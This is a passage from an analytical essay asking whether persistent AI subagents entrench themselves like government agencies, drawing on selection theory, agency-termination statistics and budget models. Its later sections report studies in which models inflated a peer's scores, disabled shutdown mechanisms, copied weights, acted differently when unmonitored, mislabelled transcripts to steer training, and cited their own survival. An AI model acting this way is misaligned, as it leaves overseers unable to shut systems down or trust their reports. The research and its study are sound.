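The other version of the view relies on natural selection instead of the calculation. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and some variants leaving more copies than others, none of which involves foresight. Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises the argument that selection influences which AI systems spread most widely and often favours "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. The definition concerns effects, not motives, so an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish even if it is only being helpful.

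For language models, much of the selection happens in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its successful attempts become more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how a trait spreads in this process. For a trait that is visible in the output, the equation is

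change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how much of the trait an attempt shows, and ω is the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait becomes more common if the attempts that show it are also the ones that training makes more likely. The reward does not have to target the trait or even be affected by it.

Suppose that in 20 of 100 attempts, a model keeps going after an error when it could have stopped and reported back. Of these 20 attempts, 12 succeed, compared with 32 of the other 80. A training step multiplies the probability of each successful attempt by 1.14 and of each failed one by 0.89. The share of persistent attempts rises from 20 to 20.8 per cent, although the developer rewarded only success. If training only repeated this reweighting on the same 100 attempts, the share could not exceed about 27 per cent,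 because persistent attempts make up 12 of the 44 successes.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They rewarded only a hidden quality, and another trait rose or fell depending on whether it happened to correlate with that quality. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with hints, some of them wrong, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much the wrong hints swayed the model. The experiments did not measure persistence, and the model was far smaller than those used as agents.

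In the simulation, selection cannot spread a trait that never appears in the model's outputs, even if the trait would have correlated with reward. If nobody asks the model to stop during its training tasks, it never refuses to stop, so training cannot reinforce refusal. Resistance to shutdown would then have to arise indirectly. For example, a model that has learned to work around errors might treat a request to stop as another error.

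That indirect route is plausible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Pushing past obstacles also works in many environments. Training might even favour motivations that aim at being selected, a family that Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls fitness-seeking. Redwood thinks these motivations are far from certain to arise, partly because some training techniques can make well-behaved motivations nearly as successful.

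Selection continues after training, when engineers keep and copy the subagents that look useful. A single review can considerably change the proportion of subagents that behave a certain way. Suppose a company has 40 subagents, and 10 of them end every report with a list of useful things they could do next. If the engineers keep 9 of those 10 and 15 of the other 30, the share that propose further work for themselves rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

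The direction depends on what the reviewers reward, though. If the engineers had instead rewarded subagents that reported their work as finished, the same process would have filled the company with subagents that stop. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly concludes that, among agents copied according to their behaviour, the ways of settling conflicts between aims that the environment rewards are the ones that persist. Its theory concerns an idealised learner and its experiments use small networks, so it supports the logic of the argument more than any forecast about subagents.

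### Training agents to accept being stopped

If training can accidentally spread persistence, developers can presumably also use it to spread acceptance of shutdown. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since it says the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

OpenAI already asks for something close to it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues list fifteen traits they want models to have, including corrigibility, or staying open to correction and redirection by people. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for these traits, and compared it with a model trained on ordinary data alone with the same computing power. The average score on a test of seven of the traits, including corrigibility, rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The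 model also did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and related behaviour. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of the 53, and the model did significantly worse on three.

This is decent evidence that a small amount of deliberate selection can change behaviour well beyond the training examples. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They attributed this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that corrigibility remained a relative weakness of recent models.

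Accepting a correction differs from accepting termination, because an agent that changes course when told to can still pursue its goal, or a revised version of it, whereas a terminated agent cannot. The training data also consisted of conversations, which are quite unlike the situation of a subagent three weeks into a standing role. Experiments in which someone tries to stop an agent mid-task are a more direct test.

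Such experiments could also help distinguish between the two versions of the view. If resistance comes from reasoning about goals, it should grow with a model's capability and with how long the model holds its role, whichever company trained it. If resistance comes from selection in training, it should differ between developers, and a developer should be able to reduce it by changing what its training rewards.

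## The case that the comparison with bureaucracies fails

A government office is hard to close partly because its staff would lose their jobs, its clients would complain, and few outsiders know exactly what it does. Sceptics argue that a subagent has none of these protections. It has no salary, career or rank, and no union or voters to defend it. Its operator can pause, copy or reset it with almost no effort, and can log everything it does. If a subagent still seemed entrenched, sceptics would look for a software fault or a role that somebody wrote into its prompt, both of which an engineer can correct.

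Even if the sceptical view is right, agents may sometimes fail to stop when they should. But it predicts that a six-month-old subagent is no harder to remove than one that started yesterday, and that a problem stays solved once an engineer has fixed its cause.

### Motives that agents lack

Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes a test for deciding which features of human organisations to carry over to groups of agents. The designer identifies the problem that a feature solves and keeps the feature only if agents have the same problem. The test also works for theories about how offices go wrong. For Parkinson's story, this means dropping the rivalry for promotion but keeping the overload. Zhu lists employment, status, careers and political legitimacy among the things that do not automatically carry over.

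Liu adds that agents do not grow into their roles through socialisation, defend their status or form informal coalitions. Their patterns of work depend on prompts, memory, tools and permissions, all of which an engineer can edit.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, think that organisation theory's ideas about dividing work, coordination costs and performance feedback apply to AI agents with some changes. Incentives are different, because an employee's depend largely on a contract, while an agent's come from a reward function that somebody specifies. Agents also have trouble keeping to an assigned role over a long exchange, which would make them bad at defending their jobs. The article reports no experiment, and it compares agents with companies, which can lose their customers, rather than with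 government bureaus.

But an agent without a career may still have reasons to continue. The reward function is an incentive, and training can accidentally spread persistence. *SurvAIval* (2026) measures self-preservation in agents that use tools. The agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of the episodes that showed self-preservation, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers sceptics a reply to the argument that any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. It points out that surviving may help an agent with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences, so the agent will not necessarily pursue survival.

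Groups can also go wrong without any ambition. For example, the teams that Shen and colleagues studied behaved less ethically than single agents, and simple forms of review did not close the gap.

### Roles that change with every task

The best experimental evidence for the sceptics comes from Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, who ran more than 20,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight models. The main comparison was between ways of assigning roles:

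- A coordinator gave every other agent its role.
- Agents took turns in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out.
- All agents chose at the same time, with only a record of the roles from earlier tasks to guide them.

In a pilot with eight agents, taking turns scored 0.724 for quality on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.503 for simultaneous choice. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking turns beat the coordinator by 0.875 to 0.767, or 14 per cent. Two open models showed gains of about 12 per cent. So the agents did best when they took turns in a fixed order and chose what to do, rather than working in a designed hierarchy or with complete freedom.

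The agents that took turns did not settle into fixed roles, and 16 of them used 115 different roles over ten tasks. They also gave up work, which Niskanen's bureau would never do. Of 60 agents that contributed nothing in one experiment, 38 had chosen to withdraw, although the rules offered them that option and they lost nothing by taking it. In a separate test with groups of 32, no agent became indispensable, and quality recovered within one round after Dochkina removed the best-connected agent.

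Going from 64 to 256 agents did not significantly improve quality, but it multiplied the cost by 4.6, even though about 45 per cent of the agents in the largest groups sat out. The experimenter chose the size of these groups, so their resemblance to a bloated department does not show that they expanded themselves.

A defender of the bureaucratic view can reply that the roles were fluid because the agents started afresh on each task. Dochkina also ran experiments in which agents built up skill profiles and the system assigned them matching subtasks. An index of role consistency was close to zero when agents chose freely, but with skill profiles it was 0.750 in groups of four and 0.906 in groups of 64. This suggests that agents can acquire something like a post once a system keeps a record of what they are good at. But this is fairly weak evidence of entrenchment, because the system assigned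 the work and agents may have kept the same roles simply because specializing is efficient.

In one comparison with fixed roles, letting agents choose their own roles raised the quality of Claude's results by 3.5 per cent but lowered that of the open model GLM-5's by 9.6 per cent. The tasks were synthetic, and other language models graded the results. No experiment tested whether agents would give up a role they had held for months.

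### Hierarchies without institutional memory

Many multi-agent systems copy the job titles of a software company. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the result a "phantom bureaucracy". In their example, a user makes a vague request and a product manager agent turns it into a detailed specification for a feature nobody wanted. The developer agent builds it as specified, and the testing agent passes it. In a human company, somebody would probably remember an earlier decision that ruled the feature out.

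Sceptics take the example to show that a chart of job titles proves little, because an office can defend its territory only if it remembers what that territory is, and these agents remember nothing. But the article is a perspective piece with invented examples and no data, and another of its examples supports the opposite conclusion. In that example, an agent adds some odd rounding code to make two parts of a program fit together. Months later, a new agent finds the code, cannot tell why it is there, assumes it is essential and builds on it. The lack of memory makes the leftover code more durable, as it did with the test watcher's habit of running every test twice.

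Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store the memory in the code repository. Each workaround would carry a weight

M(t) = M₀e^(−λt),

which shrinks over time at a rate λ that depends on whether the original fault still shows up in the data. At λ = 0.1 per day, the weight would halve in about seven days. Once it was close to zero, a passing agent would know that it could delete the workaround. They have not tested this.

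The more basic problem for the sceptics is that persistent subagents often have memory, so their argument that subagents forget is weakest for the agents that might become entrenched. Liu warns that shared memory can stabilise an error until the whole group works from it.

Operators may add shared memory anyway because it can improve the work. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, groups with shared memory scored 7.6 points higher on efficiency than a single agent, while hierarchies scored 7.9 points lower and committees 12.7 lower. These figures partly reflect the costs Liu built into the simulation. In a small test with commercial models, shared memory raised quality only from 92 to 94 and cut efficiency from 81 to 45.

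Private memories do not seem to be enough to produce institutions. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents could keep their own memories, but they barely adapted to one another, and no lasting leaders or consensus emerged. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory, but did not test the effect of adding one. Moltbook's agents also had no joint task, so the result may not apply to subagents that depend on one another's work.

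### Cheap termination and complete logs

An operator can stop a subagent with one command, and can run experiments on it that a minister cannot run on an agency. For example, the operator can copy the subagent, clear the copy's notes and compare the two, or pause it for a week to see whether anyone notices its absence.

Moltbook provides an accidental test of how well agents survive without help. After a security breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours, and each agent's operator then had to log it in again. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) sorted agents by how regularly they posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggested that an agent was running on its own schedule, and one above 1 that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent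 above 1. About three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous before the shutdown did not reappear during the study.

Li also traced six phenomena that made Moltbook famous, such as an apparent religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. People seem to have been behind much of what looked like agents building institutions. But the timing of posts is only a rough guide to who wrote them, and the agents could not log themselves back in. The episode is good evidence that an operator can make an agent's survival depend on a human decision, but it is weak evidence of what agents would do if they had the choice.

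Being easy to shut down does not limit a subagent's lifespan if nobody decides to shut it down. Suppose that the test watcher costs $10 a month, and that an engineer would need an hour, at a cost of $100, to find out whether anyone still needs it. Even if the watcher is useless, the check pays for itself only if the watcher would otherwise have run for at least another ten months. A subagent may therefore survive because it costs too little to be worth checking, which is true of few government agencies.

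The argument from logs has a similar weakness, because logs take a long time to read. Operators can record every prompt, handoff, tool call and change to memory, so in principle they know far more than Niskanen's sponsor did. But in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 records that averaged more than 15,000 lines. Each of their six experts spent over 20 hours on the work, which comes to about 48 minutes of expert time per record. At that rate, a company whose fifty subagents each produced one such record a day would need 40 hours of reading every day. Xian and colleagues also expect monitoring to cost more as systems grow, especially for general-purpose agents, which can take a wide range of actions.

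Sceptics can fairly answer that nobody has to read the logs in full. A program could extract every renewal, every refused shutdown request and the weekly token totals, which would give an operator much of what they need to spot the first two signs of self-perpetuation. But the operator still could not tell from a log, or from a token count, how much of the work was necessary.

### Software faults that look like ambition

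A subagent that is only stuck can keep spending money and look as if it is seeking a bigger budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases across 21 software frameworks, from 2023 to 2026, in which agents overran their budgets. In a typical case, an agent retries a failing step at a few cents a time and runs up thousands of dollars before its operator notices.

Khan searched for overruns, so the catalogue cannot show how common they are. Two people who classified the cases independently agreed well on which were confirmed incidents (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on the mechanism (0.44). All the mechanism categories were technical, so there was no category for an agent that overspent to pursue an aim of its own. The catalogue does show that overspending has many ordinary explanations, which an investigator should rule out first.

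Agents also fail to stop for ordinary reasons. Cemri and colleagues found that repeated steps made up 15.7 per cent of the failures in their records, and failing to recognise when a task was finished made up another 12.4 per cent. They regard these as design faults, although they still think organisational structure matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and found that repetition was still the most common failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, repetition appeared in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones, so much of it was probably a normal part of searching for an answer.

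The bureaucratic view is compatible with all of this, but it differs from the sceptical view on what happens after a repair. If engineers fix the watcher's retry loop, or delete the line in its prompt that makes it the guardian of the tests, and its spending then stays low, the sceptics are right about the watcher. If new reasons for spending keep appearing while the workload stays the same, calling each one a separate fault becomes less convincing.

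### Where the three views part

The disagreement depends on five factual questions. The first is whether government agencies become entrenched. If they do not, the bureaucratic view loses much of its support.

| Question | Bureaucratic view | Goal-pursuit view | Sceptical view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do government agencies become harder to close, and more expensive, as they age? | Yes | No prediction | Perhaps, but because of careers and politics |
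| Do agents resist termination when nothing in their instructions encourages it? | Not necessarily | Yes, and more so in capable agents with open-ended roles | Rarely, and retraining should remove it |
| Does an agent use more resources as it ages, even if its workload stays the same? | Yes | Only if the resources help with its goal | Only because of faults, and a repair ends the growth |
| Do successors continue projects that nobody needs any more? | Yes, because no one agent can see the whole | Yes, if they have the same goal | Only until somebody clears the notes |
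| Who or what keeps an unneeded agent running? | People who cannot tell whether it is safe to stop it | Mostly the agent itself | Inattentive people or a forgotten script |

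## How long government agencies last and whether their budgets grow

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never close. Downs expected bureaus to become harder to close as they aged, and the American political scientist Theodore Lowi made the same claim in 1979. If they were wrong, the bureaucratic view of AI agents starts from a mistaken picture of bureaus. Counting closures doesn't easily settle the question, because the two best-known counts of American agencies differ by a factor of about eleven.

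### Two counts of American agencies

Herbert Kaufman made the first count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compares the agencies in US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 148 were still there fifty years later. If the same share closed every year, the yearly termination rate r satisfies

(1 − r)^50 = 148/175,

which makes r about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about half of the agencies would still exist after 200 years. Kaufman called his work a pilot investigation and was open about its limits, but Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a review of the book, took his answer to be a plain yes.

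*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found a much higher rate. Lewis used the federal government's manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and recorded when each one ended. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended. That is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis gives 62 per cent. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8 per cent ended each year.

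The main reason for the difference is that Kaufman looked at only two dates. Suppose a government has 100 agencies in 1923 that never close. Over the next forty years it founds one more each year and closes each new one after five years. Anyone who compares 1923 with 1973 will find the original 100 agencies and conclude that agencies never close, although 40 have opened and closed in between.

The agencies of 1923 were also unusually likely to survive. They had already made it through their early years, and according to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, most of them carried out core functions of the state. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection favoured continuity. Lewis adds that Kaufman left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close.

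Boin and his co-authors followed 63 agencies that the US government created between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and found that 16 still existed in 2007. The table converts each count to a yearly rate, then shows how many of 100 agencies would remain after fifty years if that rate stayed constant.

| Agencies counted | Share that ended | Yearly rate | Left of 100 after 50 years |
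| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman: in existence in 1923 | 27 of 175 (15%) by 1973 | 0.3% | 85 |
| Lewis: created from 1946 | 251 of 426 (59%) by 1997 | 3.8% | 14 |
| Boin and colleagues: created 1933–36 | 47 of 63 (75%) by 2007 | 2.5% | 28 |

Lewis's rate is the better guide to what happens to a newly created agency. But it probably overstates how often the government stops doing something, because he counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its work carried on. He does not count agencies that only changed their name or moved intact to another department.

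When Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines in the mid-1990s, more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months and most of the bureau's functions ended. When it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in the same period, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. Both count as terminations, though only the first ended most of the agency's work. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the legal authority for it, so most agencies could eventually close while most of their tasks continue. Likewise, a subagent's project could continue under a successor even if the subagent itself is terminated.

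Even with this broad definition of termination, agencies seem to last longer than companies. If 3.8 per cent of agencies were terminated each year, half would be gone after about 18 years. *The mortality of companies*, a study of more than 25,000 listed North American firms between 1950 and 2009, puts their half-life at about a decade. Many of those firms disappeared through mergers, so their endings were no more final than those of agencies.

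### How the risk changes with age

An agency could have a fairly high risk of closure when it is new and still become entrenched later. Downs's claim was about this change with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested it on Lewis's data, excluding agencies that were temporary by design. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57 per cent) had ended.

One model of agency survival describes a politician who does not know whether a new agency is any good. She learns about it mainly from rare and costly failures, such as the savings and loan crisis, after which Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so she waits for more evidence than she would need if the decision were easy to undo. The model therefore predicts that very few agencies will close early on. The risk of closure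 then rises as failures accumulate at the bad agencies, and falls once most of those have closed and the rest have earned some trust.

The data fit this better than they fit a risk that falls steadily from an agency's founding. The raw termination rate peaked at about five years. The fitted curves peaked somewhere between five and twelve years, and the paper's conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate, so the timing of the peak is rather uncertain.

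The year-by-year estimates also vary more than the smooth curves do. The odds of termination were about twice as high in an agency's fifth year as in its first, but that difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The later fall is clearer for some years, including the ninth, tenth and fourteenth, but the estimated risk in the eighteenth and nineteenth years was about as high as in the fifth. Old agencies may be somewhat safer than those in their first decade, but these estimates do not show the risk falling steadily with age.

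A falling risk would not show that old agencies had become entrenched, either. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, each agency's reliability is fixed and no agency acquires allies. The risk falls only because politicians close the unreliable agencies first, as in the earlier example of 40 useful and 40 useless subagents. To support Downs, researchers would have to show that a particular agency became harder to close as it aged without becoming more useful.

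### Why agencies close

Some government agencies close because nobody needs them any more. Eight of the New Deal agencies existed to relieve the poverty and unemployment of the 1930s, and they lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the other agencies in the group. The Fixed Nitrogen Research Lab and the Steamboat Inspection Service also served the needs of another era. Entrenchment would be less of a worry if lost purpose were the main reason agencies close, but Boin and colleagues think there are too many exceptions for that. For example, Congress set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply the nation's airships, and did not eliminate it until 1995.

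Politics predicts closure better in Lewis's data. He estimated how the risk of termination changes with an agency's circumstances, holding the others constant:

| Circumstance | Risk of termination |
| --- | --- |
| A law created the agency, rather than executive action | About half |
| The president is from a different party than when the agency began | About 1.7 times |
| One party controls both Congress and the White House | About twice |
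| The country is at war | About 2.5 times |
| The agency's founders meant it to be temporary | About 3.7 times |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

An agency is at greatest risk of termination when one party creates it while controlling the whole government and the other party later takes full control. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236 per cent, but he appears to have added the separate percentages. Effects multiply in this kind of model, so his coefficients imply a risk nearly five times that of an agency under a friendly president and House in a divided government.

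The last row of the table is relevant to the bureaucratic view that growth protects a bureau. Lewis used a separate budget line as a rough sign of size and found no clear effect on survival. The size of an agency's first budget made no clear difference either. Growing later may still help, but starting out large does not seem to make an agency much safer.

Political turnover explains less about the New Deal agencies. Democrats created all of them, yet 83 per cent of those that ended did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. The Reagan administration, which came to office promising to cut bureaucracy, abolished none of them. When a party creates an agency in a hurry to deal with an emergency, that party may be the most likely to abolish it.

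Founders can also try to insulate an agency from their successors, for example by placing it outside existing departments or giving its leaders fixed terms. Lewis found in later work that such agencies survived longer. Boin and colleagues, however, found that New Deal agencies run by a board or commission were at greater risk of termination than others until they were about six and a half years old, and at lower risk afterwards. Agencies outside the existing bureaucracy showed the same reversal at about five and a half years. The study covered only 63 agencies, so these turning points are imprecise, but the results suggest that no design protects an agency throughout its life.

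The evidence is thinnest on clients, the groups an agency serves. Downs and Lowi thought that agencies became durable mainly by winning their clients' support. Carpenter and Lewis did not measure this support, because that would have required more than 6,000 ratings, one for each agency in each year. Their results count against the pattern Downs predicted, but they do not show whether clients keep particular agencies open.

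Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were closed less often when the federal deficit was large. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff and may have to buy off the agency's supporters, and that another body often takes over the programmes. The effect shrank when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one of three models it was no longer significant, but there was still no sign that deficits make closure more likely.

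Politics seems to matter at least as much outside the United States. A later overview by Kuipers, one of Boin's co-authors, includes a survival study of British executive agencies, which deliver public services with some independence from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Agencies with financial autonomy were somewhat less likely to close.

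The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 fits the political account well. President Kennedy created the agency by executive order in 1961, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and Congress established it in law in 1998. In January 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. The new administration froze foreign aid on its first day, had cancelled more than four-fifths of USAID's programmes by March, and moved what was left to the State Department on 1 July.

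USAID was then 63 years old and had a legal basis, but neither was enough to save it. Most of the people it served lived abroad and could not vote in American elections, which may have left it with weaker defenders than an agency that serves farmers or veterans. This single case shows that a determined government can dismantle a large, old agency within months, but not how common such closures are.

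### Whether officials try to enlarge their budgets

An agency could last a century without growing, so we can infer little about budgets from the evidence on survival. In Niskanen's model, the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget that the sponsor will accept. In an obituary of Niskanen, *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, Weimer (2013) calls the model's empirical record "mixed" and refers readers to Blais and Dion's *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection that reviews the first two decades of tests.

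In an early test, *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared two predictions of Niskanen's model with existing research on government and found support for neither. One prediction was about the demand for public employees. The other was that demand for public services should look elastic, which means that output rises by a larger percentage than unit cost falls. With the numbers used earlier, a 10 per cent fall in unit cost, from 60 to 54, would raise the bureau's output by 15 per cent, from 40 to 46.

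That result counts against the whole model, but it does not show which part is wrong. Officials might want larger budgets but fail to get them because legislatures are better informed than Niskanen assumed. Weimer similarly argues that any test has to assume something about how closely the sponsor oversees the bureau.

Other evidence is consistent with budget-seeking but does not demonstrate it. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991), a chapter in Blais and Dion's collection, cites a 1977 study in which the economist Thomas Borcherding tried to explain the growth of government by changes in income, wealth and population. He concluded that rising public demand accounted for only about half of the growth. Officials seeking larger budgets might have caused some of the rest, but so might any other factor he left out. His study also covered the public sector as a whole, so it cannot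 show whether individual bureaus become more expensive as they age.

The economist David Friedman thinks the model is wrong about what motivates officials. His *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* compares two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, because an official can use only the surplus for his own purposes, which is the budget minus the lowest possible cost of the work.

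This changes the model's prediction about output. In the earlier example, Niskanen's bureau produces 40 units and has nothing left over. A bureau that wants the largest surplus would produce the efficient 20 units but overcharge for them, asking for their full value of 1,600 and keeping the 400 that remains after costs.

Friedman ends by asking whether anyone else has proposed the same change. According to Weimer, Niskanen himself did in 1975, when he revised his model after a critique by the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger. In the revised version, officials care about both output and the surplus, which Niskanen called the "discretionary budget". Civil service rules stop them from taking the surplus as income, so they take it in other forms, such as putting less effort into managing their staff.

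The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy went further and argued that senior officials often prefer a smaller organisation. In his "bureau-shaping" model, they want interesting work in a small, elite office close to political power. A large department that delivers services has more money, but also more staff to manage and more that can go wrong. Dunleavy therefore expected senior officials to hand delivery over to separate agencies or contractors, even if their total budget shrank.

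Britain did something like this from the late 1980s, when its Next Steps reforms moved the delivery of many services into separate agencies. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, interviewed senior civil servants to see whether Dunleavy's model explained the change. They judged the model a significant advance on budget maximisation but still flawed. The reforms count against the claim that officials always seek larger budgets. They are weaker evidence for Dunleavy's explanation, because politicians also wanted them.

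### What carries over to agents

The record supports the claim that an organisation tends to persist when the people who could close it cannot easily judge its value and would face consequences for closing it by mistake. It does not support a general law that bureaus outlive their purpose or grow as large as their sponsors allow. Defenders who can block a closure can prolong an organisation's life further, though their effect is harder to measure.

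Carpenter and Lewis's point about judging value applies to subagents whatever they want. Their politician waits to end an agency because she lacks information, and an operator who sees a subagent's results but not its reasoning is in a similar position. Ending a subagent by mistake usually does much less harm, however, because an operator can restart it from its notes, while Congress cannot easily recreate an agency after dismissing its staff. The comparison with agencies should therefore hold best for subagents that are hard to restore or that many other agents depend on.

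Sceptics are right that a subagent has no voters or unions to defend it, but it also has no opponents. Agencies often close because somebody who opposed them comes to power, while an engineer who inherits the test watcher from a colleague is unlikely to have opposed it. An unneeded subagent could therefore outlast an unneeded agency. Poor results may not prompt a closure either, since they apparently did not do so among British agencies.

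The research on budgets applies less well to subagents. A subagent cannot enjoy a surplus as Bernie can, and it does not want a quieter office. The closest match may be an exception that Niskanen allowed, the "zealot" who cares about a bureau's output for its own sake. A subagent that ignores the cost of its tokens would fit that description, but studies of civil servants cannot show how common such subagents are.

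## Whether AI agents resist being shut down or replaced

In recent experiments, AI agents working alone have rarely resisted their own shutdown, but many have acted to prevent another agent's shutdown. None of the three views fully fits this result. Under the goal-pursuit view, an agent would protect itself first, while sceptics expect it to protect neither itself nor other agents unless its instructions or training gave it a reason to.

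### When one agent scores another

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as agents at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Each agent had an ordinary office task, such as writing a financial report or clearing a server, and doing it properly would lead to the shutdown or deletion of a peer agent. All eight models sometimes protected the peer without being asked to. They misreported the peer's results, switched off the shutdown mechanism, behaved differently when monitoring appeared to be absent, or copied the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

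*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the same team's follow-up, details one of the scenarios, which closely resembles what an orchestrator does. The agent marks 20 of its peer's answers to maths, science and factual questions and reports the average. The company's policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80 per cent, and the peer's true average is below that. Some models may be lenient markers, so the researchers subtract the rate at which the same model inflates scores when there is no shutdown policy. If a model raised its peer's average to at least 80 per cent in 60 of 100 trials with the policy and in 15 of 100 without it, the measured effect would be 45 percentage points.

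Even a small distortion can keep a peer running. Suppose an orchestrator marks 20 of the test watcher's reports, 14 are right, and the watcher needs 80 per cent to stay running. The orchestrator has to pass only two of the wrong reports. An engineer who rechecked five of the 20 at random would miss both of them 55 per cent of the time.

Agents protected peers more when the two had cooperated well in the past. Each agent read a summary of 47 rounds of trust games with its peer, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Models gave some protection even to peers with poor records.

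This matters for persistent subagents because they have time to build a good record with the agents that assess them. An orchestrator might be more lenient towards a subagent it has worked with for six months than towards a new one, which would make old subagents harder to shut down, as Downs expected of old bureaus. But the agents in these experiments only read about a relationship, and nobody has yet shown that months of real collaboration have the same effect.

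Some models, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, openly refused tasks that would end in a peer's shutdown and called the shutdown unethical. Kahn reports that Haiku 4.5 also argued that its peer deserved an appeal. An operator can respond to an open refusal by shutting the peer down directly. An inflated score is worse because it gives the operator no reason to suspect that a shutdown is needed.

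Scoring agents also respond to consequences other than shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that developers would train future models against behaviour given that label, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls. The rate was 16.7 per cent when the prompt reversed the consequence and 27.8 per cent when it stated none.

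Four models from other developers mislabelled at most 14.4 per cent of calls under the same warning, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the gap is weak evidence about which developer's models make better judges. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 per cent, though the model then gave no usable label in three-quarters of calls. Clear marking rules seem to help, and it probably also helps not to tell the scorer what will happen to an agent that fails.

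### Agents alone and agents with a peer

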